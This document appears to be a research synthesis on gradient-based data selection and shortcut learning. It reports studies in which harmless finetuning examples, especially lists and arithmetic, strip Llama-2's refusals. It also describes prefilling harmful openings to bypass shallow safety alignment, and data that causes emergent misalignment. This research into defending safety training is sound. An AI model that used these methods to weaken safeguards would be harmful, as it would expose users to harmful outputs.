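A skewed selection does not necessarily produce a skewed classifier. If training continues indefinitely on data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the two kinds of example require

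w₁ + 1.5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 1.5w₂ ≥ 1

The smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. As long as the data contains some conflicting examples, the final classifier gives alarming words no weight, even if 99% of the examples agree.

With no conflicting examples, only the first requirement remains, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are about 0.31 and 0.46. Every conflicting case then has a margin of 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38, so the classifier would refuse to explain how to close a frozen program and would provide the medical records.

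Real training stops early, so the outcome depends on the proportions of agreeing and conflicting examples. The first step moves the weights in the direction (a, b(2p − 1)), where p is the agreeing share of the training data. After this step, the classifier gets conflicting cases right only if a² exceeds b²(2p − 1), which here means p below about 72%. Above that level, it gets them wrong at first and classifies them correctly later. The table gives approximate times for gradient descent on the whole training set with a learning rate of 0.1.

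| Agreeing share of training data | Steps until conflicting cases come out right |
|---|---|
| 60% (the pool) | 1 |
| 69% | 1 |
| 87% | about 40 |
| 99% | about 1,200 |
| 100% | never |

The correction takes longer at 99% because conflicting examples contribute so little to each update. They start to matter only once the classifier fits the agreeing examples well and the gradients from those agreeing examples have shrunk. After 100 steps, the classifier still gets every conflicting case wrong, even though training appears to have worked, with 99% accuracy on the training data and an average loss of about 0.05.

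Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this arrangement in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They proved that the incidental feature's contribution, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when agreement is higher. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

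The researchers also tested neural networks on images with an added incidental feature. They began with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting images, then duplicated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The copies added no information, but networks trained on them relied more on the incidental feature, so proportions alone were enough to change what the networks learned.

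Longer training does not reliably fix this either. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added 298 noise features to the two-feature problem and made the incidental feature ten times as large as the core one. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, and the two features agreed in 90% of them. After 50,000 passes, the training loss was about a billionth, but the classifier did worse than chance on test data in which the features agreed in only 10% of examples.

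The classifier had used the incidental feature for the agreeing examples and memorized the conflicting ones by their noise. It was right on only about 30% of new conflicting examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the incidental feature when conflicting examples are few, noise features are many and the incidental feature is large enough. A language model has ample capacity to memorize a few conflicting examples, so keeping only a handful may not be enough. Experiments on language models are needed to find out how many would be.

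### Features that the model learns early

The example so far gives both features the same simple form, but in practice an alarming word is easier to detect than harmful intent. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the simpler of two features that predict the answer, which is called *simplicity bias*.

A common feature can also slow the learning of a rarer one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction λ also has another. Both features appear only in that class, so the presence of either identifies it. Once the network can recognize the class from the common feature, its loss is low and little gradient remains for learning the rarer one.

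Their theorem limits how well the network learns the rarer feature. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an example with only the rarer feature, the probability is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

If λ is 0.1 and the network is 99.99% confident on its training examples, this limit is 72%. The proof assumes a small network and classes that are easy to separate.

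The researchers also trained a deeper network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. It perfectly classified new photographs altered the same way but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. The animals' shapes were visible throughout training, but the network had learned to use brightness instead.

Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two linked features of unequal strength in a network that behaves almost linearly. It also notes that starvation can be useful if the stronger feature is just as dependable in deployment, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that might be accidents of the training data.

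Selection by gradient alignment can create the conditions for starvation by making a shared feature more common. Suppose every selected harmful request contains an alarming word and one in ten also asks for private records. The classifier may then learn little about private records, because the alarming word already identifies those requests as harmful. This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover data selection.

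The ranking also depends on when in training the examples are scored. In the two-feature classifier, an example's gradient shrinks as the classifier gets better at it, so an example it still gets wrong has a much larger gradient. After 100 steps on data that is 99% agreeing, each agreeing target example has a gradient factor, 1/(1 + e^M), of about 0.036, while a conflicting one has a factor of about 0.75. In a target set of twenty, a single conflicting example therefore slightly outweighs the nineteen agreeing ones. The effective m falls from 0.9 to about −0.05, so the ranking slightly favours conflicting candidates.

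Scoring candidates after a warm-up might therefore correct some of the skew, if the model learned during the warm-up to rely on the incidental feature. But the target set must contain at least one conflicting example, because if all twenty agree, m stays at 1 however long the warm-up lasts.

### Accidental agreement in small target sets

A small target set can lean toward an incidental feature by chance. If each target example is equally likely to agree or conflict, the standard deviation of m is 1/√n for n examples, or 0.22 for twenty examples and 0.06 for 285. If twelve of twenty agree, which would not be unusual, m is 0.2. At the noise level used earlier, about 75% of the top 5% would then agree, compared with 60% of the whole pool.

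Target examples also have many incidental features. Suppose the developer draws the twenty examples from a source in which fifty such features are independent and balanced. The chance that at least one feature has an m of 0.6 or more in either direction is about 45%. The developer would have no particular reason to check that feature.

Dividing a target set into subtasks makes each average less reliable. The smallest LESS target set has nine examples, one per language, and LESS scores each language separately. With only one example, m is either +1 or −1 for every two-valued feature, so the selector cannot separate what the task requires from the peculiarities of that example. Two other benchmarks have three and five examples per subtask. Because these numbers are odd, m can never be exactly zero for such a feature. LESS takes each candidate's highest score across subtasks, so differences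 among the subtasks may restore some variety to the selected set.

He et al. provide evidence from a real gradient selector. Their ten target requests all concerned illegal activities. They finetuned one copy of a chat model on the 100 harmless examples most similar to the harmful answers, and another copy on the 100 least similar. The table shows the attack success rates for this one-sided score and for their two-sided score.

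| Dataset | Score | Highest-scoring 100 | Lowest-scoring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Two-sided | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Two-sided | 53.3% | 17.5% |

On Dolly, the one-sided score ranked the data almost backwards. He and colleagues suggest that the similarity score missed some confounding factor. Features common to the harmful and safe answers may have dominated the one-sided score, whereas the two-sided score largely cancels them. The experiment does not identify these features, but it shows that alignment with a small target set can depend mostly on something other than the behavior the set represents.

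### The opening words of a refusal

Much of the safety signal in a refusal may come from its opening words, which are also its most uniform part. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they finetuned this model on 100 harmful answers, the loss and gradient were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Six steps of finetuning raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

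*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores to probabilities. The gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. An unexpected opening token with a probability of 0.1 therefore has a gradient of size 0.9, while a predictable later token with a probability of 0.99 has one of size 0.01. Even a model without safety training can predict much of a refusal once it has read "I cannot", so it has less to learn from the rest. Lyu and colleagues prove that later gradients become very small if the model is nearly certain of every later token.

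Their measurements support a weaker version of this claim. In two Llama models without safety training, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but leveled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the gradient with respect to the token's raw score is still half its maximum size. Each later token therefore contributes less, but a refusal may contain hundreds of them.

Related work also suggests that safety training affects early tokens most. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based safety training concentrates on the positions that decide whether a response will be harmful. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, compared a safety-trained Llama model with one that had no safety training. A measure of the difference between their next-token predictions fell from about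 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 at later positions, where the safety-trained model kept many of the other model's preferences for formatting and punctuation.

Averaging the target gradients could give the opening still more influence. If twenty refusals begin the same way but give unrelated explanations, averaging keeps the opening's contribution at full size and shrinks the contributions that differ between explanations to about 1/√20, or 22%, of their individual size. The average would then match candidates with the same opening better than candidates that give similar reasons in different words. None of these studies tested this prediction with a data selector.

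The opening of a response does affect its safety, however. When Qi and colleagues forced a Llama 2 model without safety training to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A selector that favors such openings may therefore make a model safer in ordinary use, but this protection can fail when something prevents the usual opening. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time.

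### When the selection does little harm

If the target set is balanced (m = 0), the incidental feature has no influence on the ranking. The selected data should then have about the same share of agreeing examples as the pool, which is 60% in the example. Balancing the target set keeps selection from adding to the pool's skew but does not remove the skew already there. The target set also needs to be balanced for every incidental feature that matters, including those the developer has not noticed.

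The effect also shrinks when candidates differ in the core feature, as they do in a pool of mixed instruction data. Suppose some candidates show it at full strength and others lack it. The core term is then a² for the former and zero for the latter, and every candidate with the core feature ranks above every candidate without it if

a² > 2b²m

With a = 1 and b = 1.5, this requires m below about 0.22. At m = 1, a candidate with only the incidental feature scores 0.56, while a conflicting one scores −0.31 even though it has the core feature. In the opening example, the weather apology would therefore rank above the long refusal with numbered reasons.

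Even when the core feature dominates the ranking, the budget determines whether conflicting examples are selected. Suppose a pool of 200,000 examples contains 8,000 refusals, and 4,800 match the target set's style while 3,200 conflict with it. Ignoring noise, a selector that ranks all the refusals first would keep all of them with a budget of 10,000. With a budget of 4,000, it would keep only refusals that match the style. The larger budget would do less harm here, even though the scores and the target set are the same.

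A skewed selection may also cause no errors if the core feature is larger than the incidental one. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a classifier trained only on agreeing examples still classifies conflicting cases correctly, with a margin of 0.6. The incidental feature would also do no harm if it were as reliable in deployment as in the selected data, for example in a service where alarming words appeared only in harmful requests.

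## What do gradient selectors pick from real instruction data?

Two studies used nearly the same score but describe what it selects very differently. Xia et al. report that LESS finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target, even when the wording differs. He et al. used a simplified version of LESS to look for harmless examples that weaken refusals, and it selected many lists and arithmetic problems.

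Both studies ran gradient selectors on real instruction data, so they are more direct evidence than the two-feature classifier. But the researchers mostly read and described the selected examples. They did not label features across the whole pool beforehand, so over-sampling is hard to measure.

### Three comparisons from LESS

The claim about reasoning is based on three target examples, one from each benchmark. For each target, Xia and colleagues compared the top choices of three selectors. LESS compares gradients. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, compares words. RDS compares *hidden states*, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text.

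| Target example | BM25's choice | RDS's choice | LESS's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in Bengali about a passage, answered with a year | Fill in a missing word in Bengali | Classify a hateful post in Bengali | A question in English about a passage, answered with a year |
| A multiple-choice question in elementary mathematics | A multiple-choice question about combinations | A multiple-choice question about a story | A multiple-choice question about ratios |
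| Is this sentence about basketball plausible? | A question about a basketball final | Is Y2K relevant to the plot of *The Godfather*? | Are peanuts vegetables? |

The Bengali case is the best support for the claim. BM25 and RDS selected Bengali examples of other tasks, while LESS selected an example of the same task in another language. But the answers in the target and in LESS's example are both four-digit numbers ("1905" and "1998"), so a selector that only matched the form of the answer could have made the same choice. This alternative is plausible because the loss covers only the answer's tokens.

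The other two cases are weaker. BM25 also found a mathematics question, though a slightly harder one. In the basketball case, Xia and colleagues judged that RDS captured the task as well as LESS did.

LESS's choice of sources has the same ambiguity. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it selected mainly from FLAN V2, a large collection of existing language tasks. For TydiQA, which asks questions about passages, it favored Dolly, which contains many such questions. For BBH, whose answers include reasoning steps, it selected mostly examples with written-out reasoning. In each case, the selected data resembled the target in both reasoning and format. Xia and colleagues also read some of the lowest-scoring examples and found no clear pattern.

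The comparisons therefore show that LESS can select examples without relying on the language of the question, but not that it can do so without relying on the form of the answer. Testing this would require candidates whose answers have an unusual form for the type of question, such as a question about a passage with a paragraph-long answer, or an arithmetic problem whose answer is a year.

LESS chose useful data. A Llama 2 model trained on its selection scored 56.2 on TydiQA, compared with 52.7 for both BM25's selection and a random sample, and 46.8 for RDS's selection. But the test answers had the same format as the target answers, so some of the gain could have come from matching the format.

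### Lists and arithmetic among harmless examples

He et al. selected examples from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after using keywords to remove harmful requests and refusals. They finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused essentially every harmful request beforehand. Unless noted otherwise, the results below use their two-sided score and the ten requests about illegal activities.

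Of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list, and many others asked for several items or a multi-step process. In about half of the top Dolly examples, the answer began as a list. When the researchers instead used ten hate-speech requests as targets, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were mathematics or unit-conversion problems. Unit conversion has no obvious connection to hate speech, so the selector was probably responding to something other than subject matter.

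He et al. did not count the lists in all of Alpaca, so the enrichment ratio is unknown. It would be 4.5 if a tenth of the pool asked for lists but only 1.5 if three-tenths did. They measured average similarity to the harmful answers, which was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school math problems from GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. These differences are small, but they suggest that lists rank above typical examples.

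Lists and arithmetic may have scored highly for the same reason. The gradients covered only the first ten tokens of each answer, so the score depended on how answers began. A list begins with its first item and an arithmetic answer with a number, while a refusal usually begins with an apology. He and colleagues suggest that training on the selected examples shifts the model's opening words from an apology toward something like "1. The first step is". The selector may therefore favor examples that answer immediately, of which lists and arithmetic are two common types.

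The selected data had a large effect on safety. The table shows attack success rates on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five training runs. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-3.5 gave the response the highest of five harmfulness grades.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by gradients (two-sided score) | 66.5% | 53.3% |
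| 100 chosen by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, about the same as training on the gradient selection from Alpaca. The top examples chosen by hidden states were all lists, while the gradient selection was more varied, so gradient scores are not the only scores that rank lists highly.

Examples selected using scores from Llama 2 also weakened the safety of other models, though less than that of Llama 2 itself. Compared with random examples, they raised attack success from 25.9% to 43.3% in Llama 3 and from 34.2% to 48.8% in Gemma.

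*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a later study, suggests that such rankings explain only part of the damage. It also finetuned models on 100 harmless examples and found that examples with the least gradient conflict did less damage to safety than a random sample. But attack success still exceeded 52% in every condition.

### The lowest-ranked examples were harmful too

The one-sided score measures similarity to harmful answers alone. On Alpaca, the examples at both ends of its ranking produced attack success rates far above the 13.0% for random examples. The standard deviations across runs were 17 and 11 percentage points, too large to determine which end was worse.

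The researchers found the problem only because they also trained on the lowest-ranked examples. If they had compared only the top examples with a random sample, they would have concluded that the score worked. On Dolly, even that comparison would have raised doubts, because the top examples did slightly less damage than the random sample.

One possible explanation is that examples from the same end of a ranking resemble one another more than random examples do. A hundred similar examples might push a model further in one direction, and so away from its safety training, than a hundred varied ones. Testing this would require comparing sets that are equally varied but have different scores.

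Subtracting similarity to the safe answers restored the expected order on both datasets, but the supposedly safest Dolly examples still led to a higher attack success rate than the random sample (17.5% against 8.2%). The gap may be due to chance, since results for that group varied by 12 points between runs.

The two-sided score was also sensitive to the target set. In a separate check, the top Alpaca examples gave 54.8% with ten harmful targets and 17.1% with five.

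In another check, He and colleagues varied the style of the *safe* answers, which comes close to testing the effect of twenty uniform apologies. With hate-speech requests as targets, they tried safe answers that mostly began with the same stock refusal, more varied safe answers, and both together. The top 100 examples gave 34.8% with the stock refusals, 24.1% with the varied answers and 40.2% with both. The standard deviations ranged from 12 to 20 points, too large to tell whether uniform refusals made the ranking better or worse.

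### What happened when random answers became lists

To test whether the formats themselves mattered, He and colleagues first drew random examples of each kind from Alpaca. Training on 100 lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4% and training on 100 math problems gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a general sample. But lists may also differ from other examples in subject or length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

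Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists or bullet points, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning, raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%. The requests and the content of the answers stayed the same, so the layout itself caused a large loss of refusals, rather than just correlating with another cause.

The size of the effect may depend on the test. The samples He and colleagues published include requests for step-by-step instructions, a tutorial and an outline of steps, which naturally call for lists. A test made up of requests for essays or letters might show a smaller effect, which would fit Xiao and colleagues' results on matching styles.

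Layout also does not explain the whole ranking. Every example in GSM8K is a school mathematics problem, yet attack success rates differed widely with the examples used for training. The rate was 53.4% for the 100 highest-scoring examples, 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring and 41.0% for a random sample. The models trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples had similar accuracy in mathematics, at 21.0% and 19.2%. The score evidently reflects differences between problems in the same broad format, although He and colleagues did not say what they were.

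### Whether a list is a spurious feature

The rewriting experiment shows that list formatting helps cause the change in Llama 2's refusals, so it is a good guide to how training on an example will affect them. This makes "spurious" an awkward word for it, even though formatting is a poor guide to whether an example contains harmful content. Advice on saving money, for example, is equally harmless as a list or a paragraph.

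A high score is therefore not evidence of harmful content. Reddy and colleagues likewise found failed tool calls and direct responses among the possible sources of safety loss in Tulu 3, although neither is harmful in itself.

The effect also depends on the model. Qi and colleagues showed that Llama 2's refusals rely heavily on their opening words, and a list replaces those words with a number. A model that could still refuse after starting a list might lose much less safety. List formatting can therefore cause unsafe behavior in one model and still be incidental, because the link may not hold in another model or in deployment. Stock apologies have the same limitation, since they protect a model only while it can begin its response with one.

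When filtering data, the remedy depends on whether an example's content or its layout is weakening refusals. If the content is harmful, the obvious remedy is to remove the example. If the cause is a harmless layout such as a list, removing every list would also remove useful training data, and adding refusals of harmful requests for lists might work better. A developer cannot tell from the ranking alone whether content or layout is the cause.

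### Scoring against a concept

One way to reduce the influence of surface features is to replace the target text with something more abstract. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that influence functions match the target's wording too closely because they estimate an effect on the probability of particular tokens. A developer usually cares about a general trait, which a model could express in many different words.

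Their method represents the trait by a *concept vector*, a direction in the model's hidden states associated with, for example, malicious responses. If v is this direction and a(x) is the hidden state at one layer when the model processes text x, the strength of the concept is v · a(x). The influence of training example z is then

influence(z) = ∇[v · a(x)] · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters and H is the Hessian. The formula replaces the gradient of the target's loss with the gradient of the concept's strength. It still uses a target text x, so the wording of that text can still affect the result.

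Kowal and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were faulty and half were sound. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. An AI judge scored the trained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

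The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the most or least influence, and retrained the models. Concept Influence changed the models' behavior more predictably than ordinary influence functions did across the datasets and both traits. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset of the most influential examples gave a score around ten times as high.

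The evidence that ordinary influence functions favor surface features is much thinner. It comes from one response, in which a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by subject using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into more interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favored groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

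A follow-up experiment gives this example some support. The researchers removed whole groups of examples in order of influence, and removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence had a greater effect on the evil score. But the experiment used the same model, dataset and trait, so it doesn't establish how often ordinary influence functions make the mistake. Unlike LESS, both methods used an approximate Hessian.

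Concept vectors can also work without parameter gradients. The simplest version, Vector Filter, scores an example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example expresses the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions.

Vector Filter did best on OASST1, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions with very small selections, though within the margin of error, and better with selections of more than 10% of the data.

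Vector Filter was less reliable when the faulty data did not resemble the behavior being tested. It sometimes completely failed to find the math mistakes that made a model more malicious, while the gradient methods could still find them. A concept vector may help a selector ignore some wording, but developers have to derive the vector from examples. If all the malicious examples were numbered lists, the vector could also encode that format.

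### Comparing gradients with simple word matching

If a gradient selector mostly matched surface features, a word-matching method that takes little compute should do nearly as well. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on several tasks. In one, each selector chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples drawn from Tulu 3, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. RDS+ is a version of RDS that averages hidden states over the whole text.

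| Selector | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (three samples) | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

BM25 did better than LESS on GSM8K and worse on the other two tests. LESS did no better than random selection on any of the three, whereas Xia and colleagues reported consistent gains. Jiao and colleagues used one checkpoint for LESS instead of four, as well as a newer model and a different pool, so the comparison is not an exact replication. But it shows that the benefit of gradient selection depends on the setting.

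The other relevant task was to find the training examples that support a fact. On an existing test with Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 ranked 86% of the supporting examples in its top 50 results, compared with 17% for LESS. The test favored BM25, which matches words, because the supporting examples often contained the same words as the fact.

Jiao and colleagues therefore built another test in which some training examples gave false answers, such as Google in place of Microsoft, which removed much of the overlap in wording. BM25 now scored 24%, compared with 57% for LESS and 58% for plain cosine similarity between gradients. Gradients can evidently detect relationships that word matching misses.

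Even on the original test, the examples that LESS chose influenced the model more than BM25's did, although LESS had found far fewer of the examples that stated the facts. The researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the correct fact 39.3% of the time without BM25's choices and 29.3% without LESS's. As with the lists, how relevant an example looks to a reader was a poor guide to its effect in training.

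### Mistaking refusals for unsafe answers

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether gradients could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations, using a separate set of unsafe examples as targets. In a harder version, they added between 66 and 121 conflicting examples, which paired similar harmful requests with refusals.

The table shows the *average precision* of each ranking, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. Average precision is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the other examples. A random ranking would score below 0.01. WildGuard is a model trained specifically to recognize unsafe text.

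| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Hidden states, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The accuracy of LESS dropped sharply because it ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. The drop was largest for unsafe data from JailbreakBench, where its average precision with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.767 to 0.114. Matching hidden states had the same weakness, but WildGuard was almost unaffected.

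Jiao and colleagues attribute the errors to similarities in style, but their experiment doesn't isolate style, because the refusals and the unsafe examples also had harmful requests in common. Whichever explanation is right, a safety filter that makes these errors could delete the examples that teach a model how to respond to harmful requests. The benchmark tested only one-sided gradient scores. Subtracting similarity to safe answers, as He and colleagues did, might have corrected some of the errors.

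The choice of target text mattered even more. When the researchers replaced the prepared unsafe answers with unsafe responses written by the model itself, LESS's average precision on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002 with Pythia-1B. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such failures. A long harmful response consists mostly of ordinary words, and their combined gradients can outweigh those of the few words that make it harmful.

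Pan and colleagues instead used as targets unsafe training examples that a classifier had flagged and people had checked. They added unsafe examples and refusals to about 41,600 ordinary conversations, then searched the combined set. When the unsafe examples came from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, 51 of the 100 examples that their gradient method ranked highest for Llama-3-8B were unsafe, while WildGuard found 46.

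With the other source, XSTest-Response, WildGuard found unsafe examples better than the gradient method did (average precision 0.859 against 0.741). Yet when Pan and colleagues removed each method's top 100 examples and retrained Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the gradient method and 15% with WildGuard. This fits the evidence that gradients can identify influential examples even when they are worse at recognizing unsafe text. But the test had only 20 harmful requests, so the difference is one successful attack against three.

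## What happens to known shortcuts when training data is pruned?

Some older classification datasets, unlike Alpaca, Dolly and Tulu 3, have labels for their incidental features, so researchers can count shortcuts exactly. Researchers have used these datasets to study *data pruning*, which discards part of a training set to save computation. The results are indirect evidence about gradient alignment, because most pruning scores measure an example's difficulty and don't use a target set.

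The Waterbirds dataset shows why the labels help. Its creators placed photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, so they know both the core feature (the bird) and the incidental one (the background) in every image. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) counts 56 waterbirds on land out of 1,113. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right, but it would misclassify every bird on the other background. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, would be zero.

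### Measuring the skew in a pruned dataset

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, pruned ten datasets with known shortcuts, eight of images and two of text. They compared five scores. Three of these come from a model trained on the whole dataset:

- *EL2N* is the length of the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If a model gives a waterbird on water a 95% chance of being a waterbird, the score is about 0.07. If it gives a waterbird on land only 30%, the score is 0.99.
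- *Uncertainty* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.
- *Forgetting* counts how often the model learned an example during training and then got it wrong again.

The other two scores use a pretrained model's hidden states. SelfSup measures how far an example is from the nearest cluster of examples, and SupProto measures how far it is from the center of its class.

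The researchers then kept the highest-scoring (hard) examples, the lowest-scoring (easy) ones, those nearest the median, a stratified sample from 50 bands of scores, or a random sample. For comparison, they built group-balanced subsets using shortcut labels that a developer would not normally have. Every subset had equal numbers of examples from each class where possible.

To measure the shortcut's strength in a subset, they defined its *bias level* as the largest value, over all classes y and incidental features a, of

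P(a | y) / P(a)

The bias level is a feature's frequency within a class divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. In the full Waterbirds training set, water is the background in 95% of waterbird images but only 26% of all images, which gives a bias level of 3.67. The measure depends on class sizes (with two equal classes it cannot exceed 2), so it is only useful for comparing subsets with the same class balance.

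Urbancars-C contains pictures of city and country cars, each with an object that usually matches the car's setting. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 10% of the dataset and found a bias level of 1.92 when they chose examples at random, 2.0 when they kept those with easy EL2N scores and 1.54 when they kept those with hard ones. If both classes were equally skewed, keeping hard examples raised the share of pictures with a conflicting object from 4% to 23%, and keeping easy examples removed essentially all such pictures.

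The likely reason is that a model learns a strong shortcut early. Examples that fit the shortcut then look easy and those that conflict with it look hard, even if the birds or cars in them are equally clear.

The hidden-state scores were much less sensitive to the shortcut. On Urbancars-C, selecting by SelfSup gave a bias level of 1.92 or 1.93 whichever examples the researchers kept. They concluded that such scores are less likely to worsen bias. The Waterbirds results support this conclusion less strongly, with levels from 1.89 to 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random subset. The maximum level, 2.00, means that one background appeared with only one kind of bird.

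### Easy and hard examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues next trained a classifier on each subset. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, when they used EL2N scores to choose which 40% of the data to keep.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Easy | Random | Hard | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 30.2 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| Colored MNIST | Color of the digit | 0.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
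| Urbancars-A | Background and object | 7.2 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Urbancars-B | Background | 15.6 | 44.8 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| Urbancars-C | Nearby object | 49.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 61.6 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Indoors or outdoors | 58.6 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| NICO-spurious | Setting, such as grass | 32.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| CelebA (hair color) | Sex | 79.0 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 71.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | Mention of a social group | 43.2 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 72.0 |
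| MultiNLI (contradictions) | Words such as "never" | 46.0 | 60.5 | 46.0 | 57.6 |

Keeping easy examples did worse than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the damage did not show up in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 95.2% for the easy subset and 98.0% for the hard one, but worst-group accuracy differed by 44 points.

Keeping hard examples beat random selection on six datasets but did worse than random selection on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The last two are the only text datasets in the study, so the advantage of hard examples may not carry over to language models. On CelebA, keeping easy examples gave the best result. Mislabelling may explain this, because a wrong label makes an example look hard, and *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports that some CelebA labels are incorrect.

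Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Worst-group accuracy for random subsets of CelebA was 75.6% when the researchers kept 10% of the data, 58.9% at 40% and 73.3% at 60%. More data should not make a model so much worse, so the two-point advantage of hard examples on Urbancars-C means little.

### Low bias without robustness

Pruning can strengthen a shortcut even when the selection is random. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 67.3% with a random 60% of the data to 40.5% with a random 10%. The share of conflicting images stayed about the same, but the smaller subset had only about a dozen in each class. Dharmasiri and colleagues also kept the number of training steps constant, so the model went through the 10% subset about 1,000 times. That would give it plenty of chances to memorize the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did.

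Training on the hardest 10% of examples helped, giving 68.5%. The hardest 5% gave 31.9%, worse than the 44.7% from random selection, even though hard subsets had the lowest bias levels. Results on the text datasets were much worse. Training on the hardest 10% of MultiNLI gave an *average* accuracy of 19.5%. Guessing among its three classes would give about 33%, so the model must have learned something wrong, possibly from mislabelled or ambiguous sentences.

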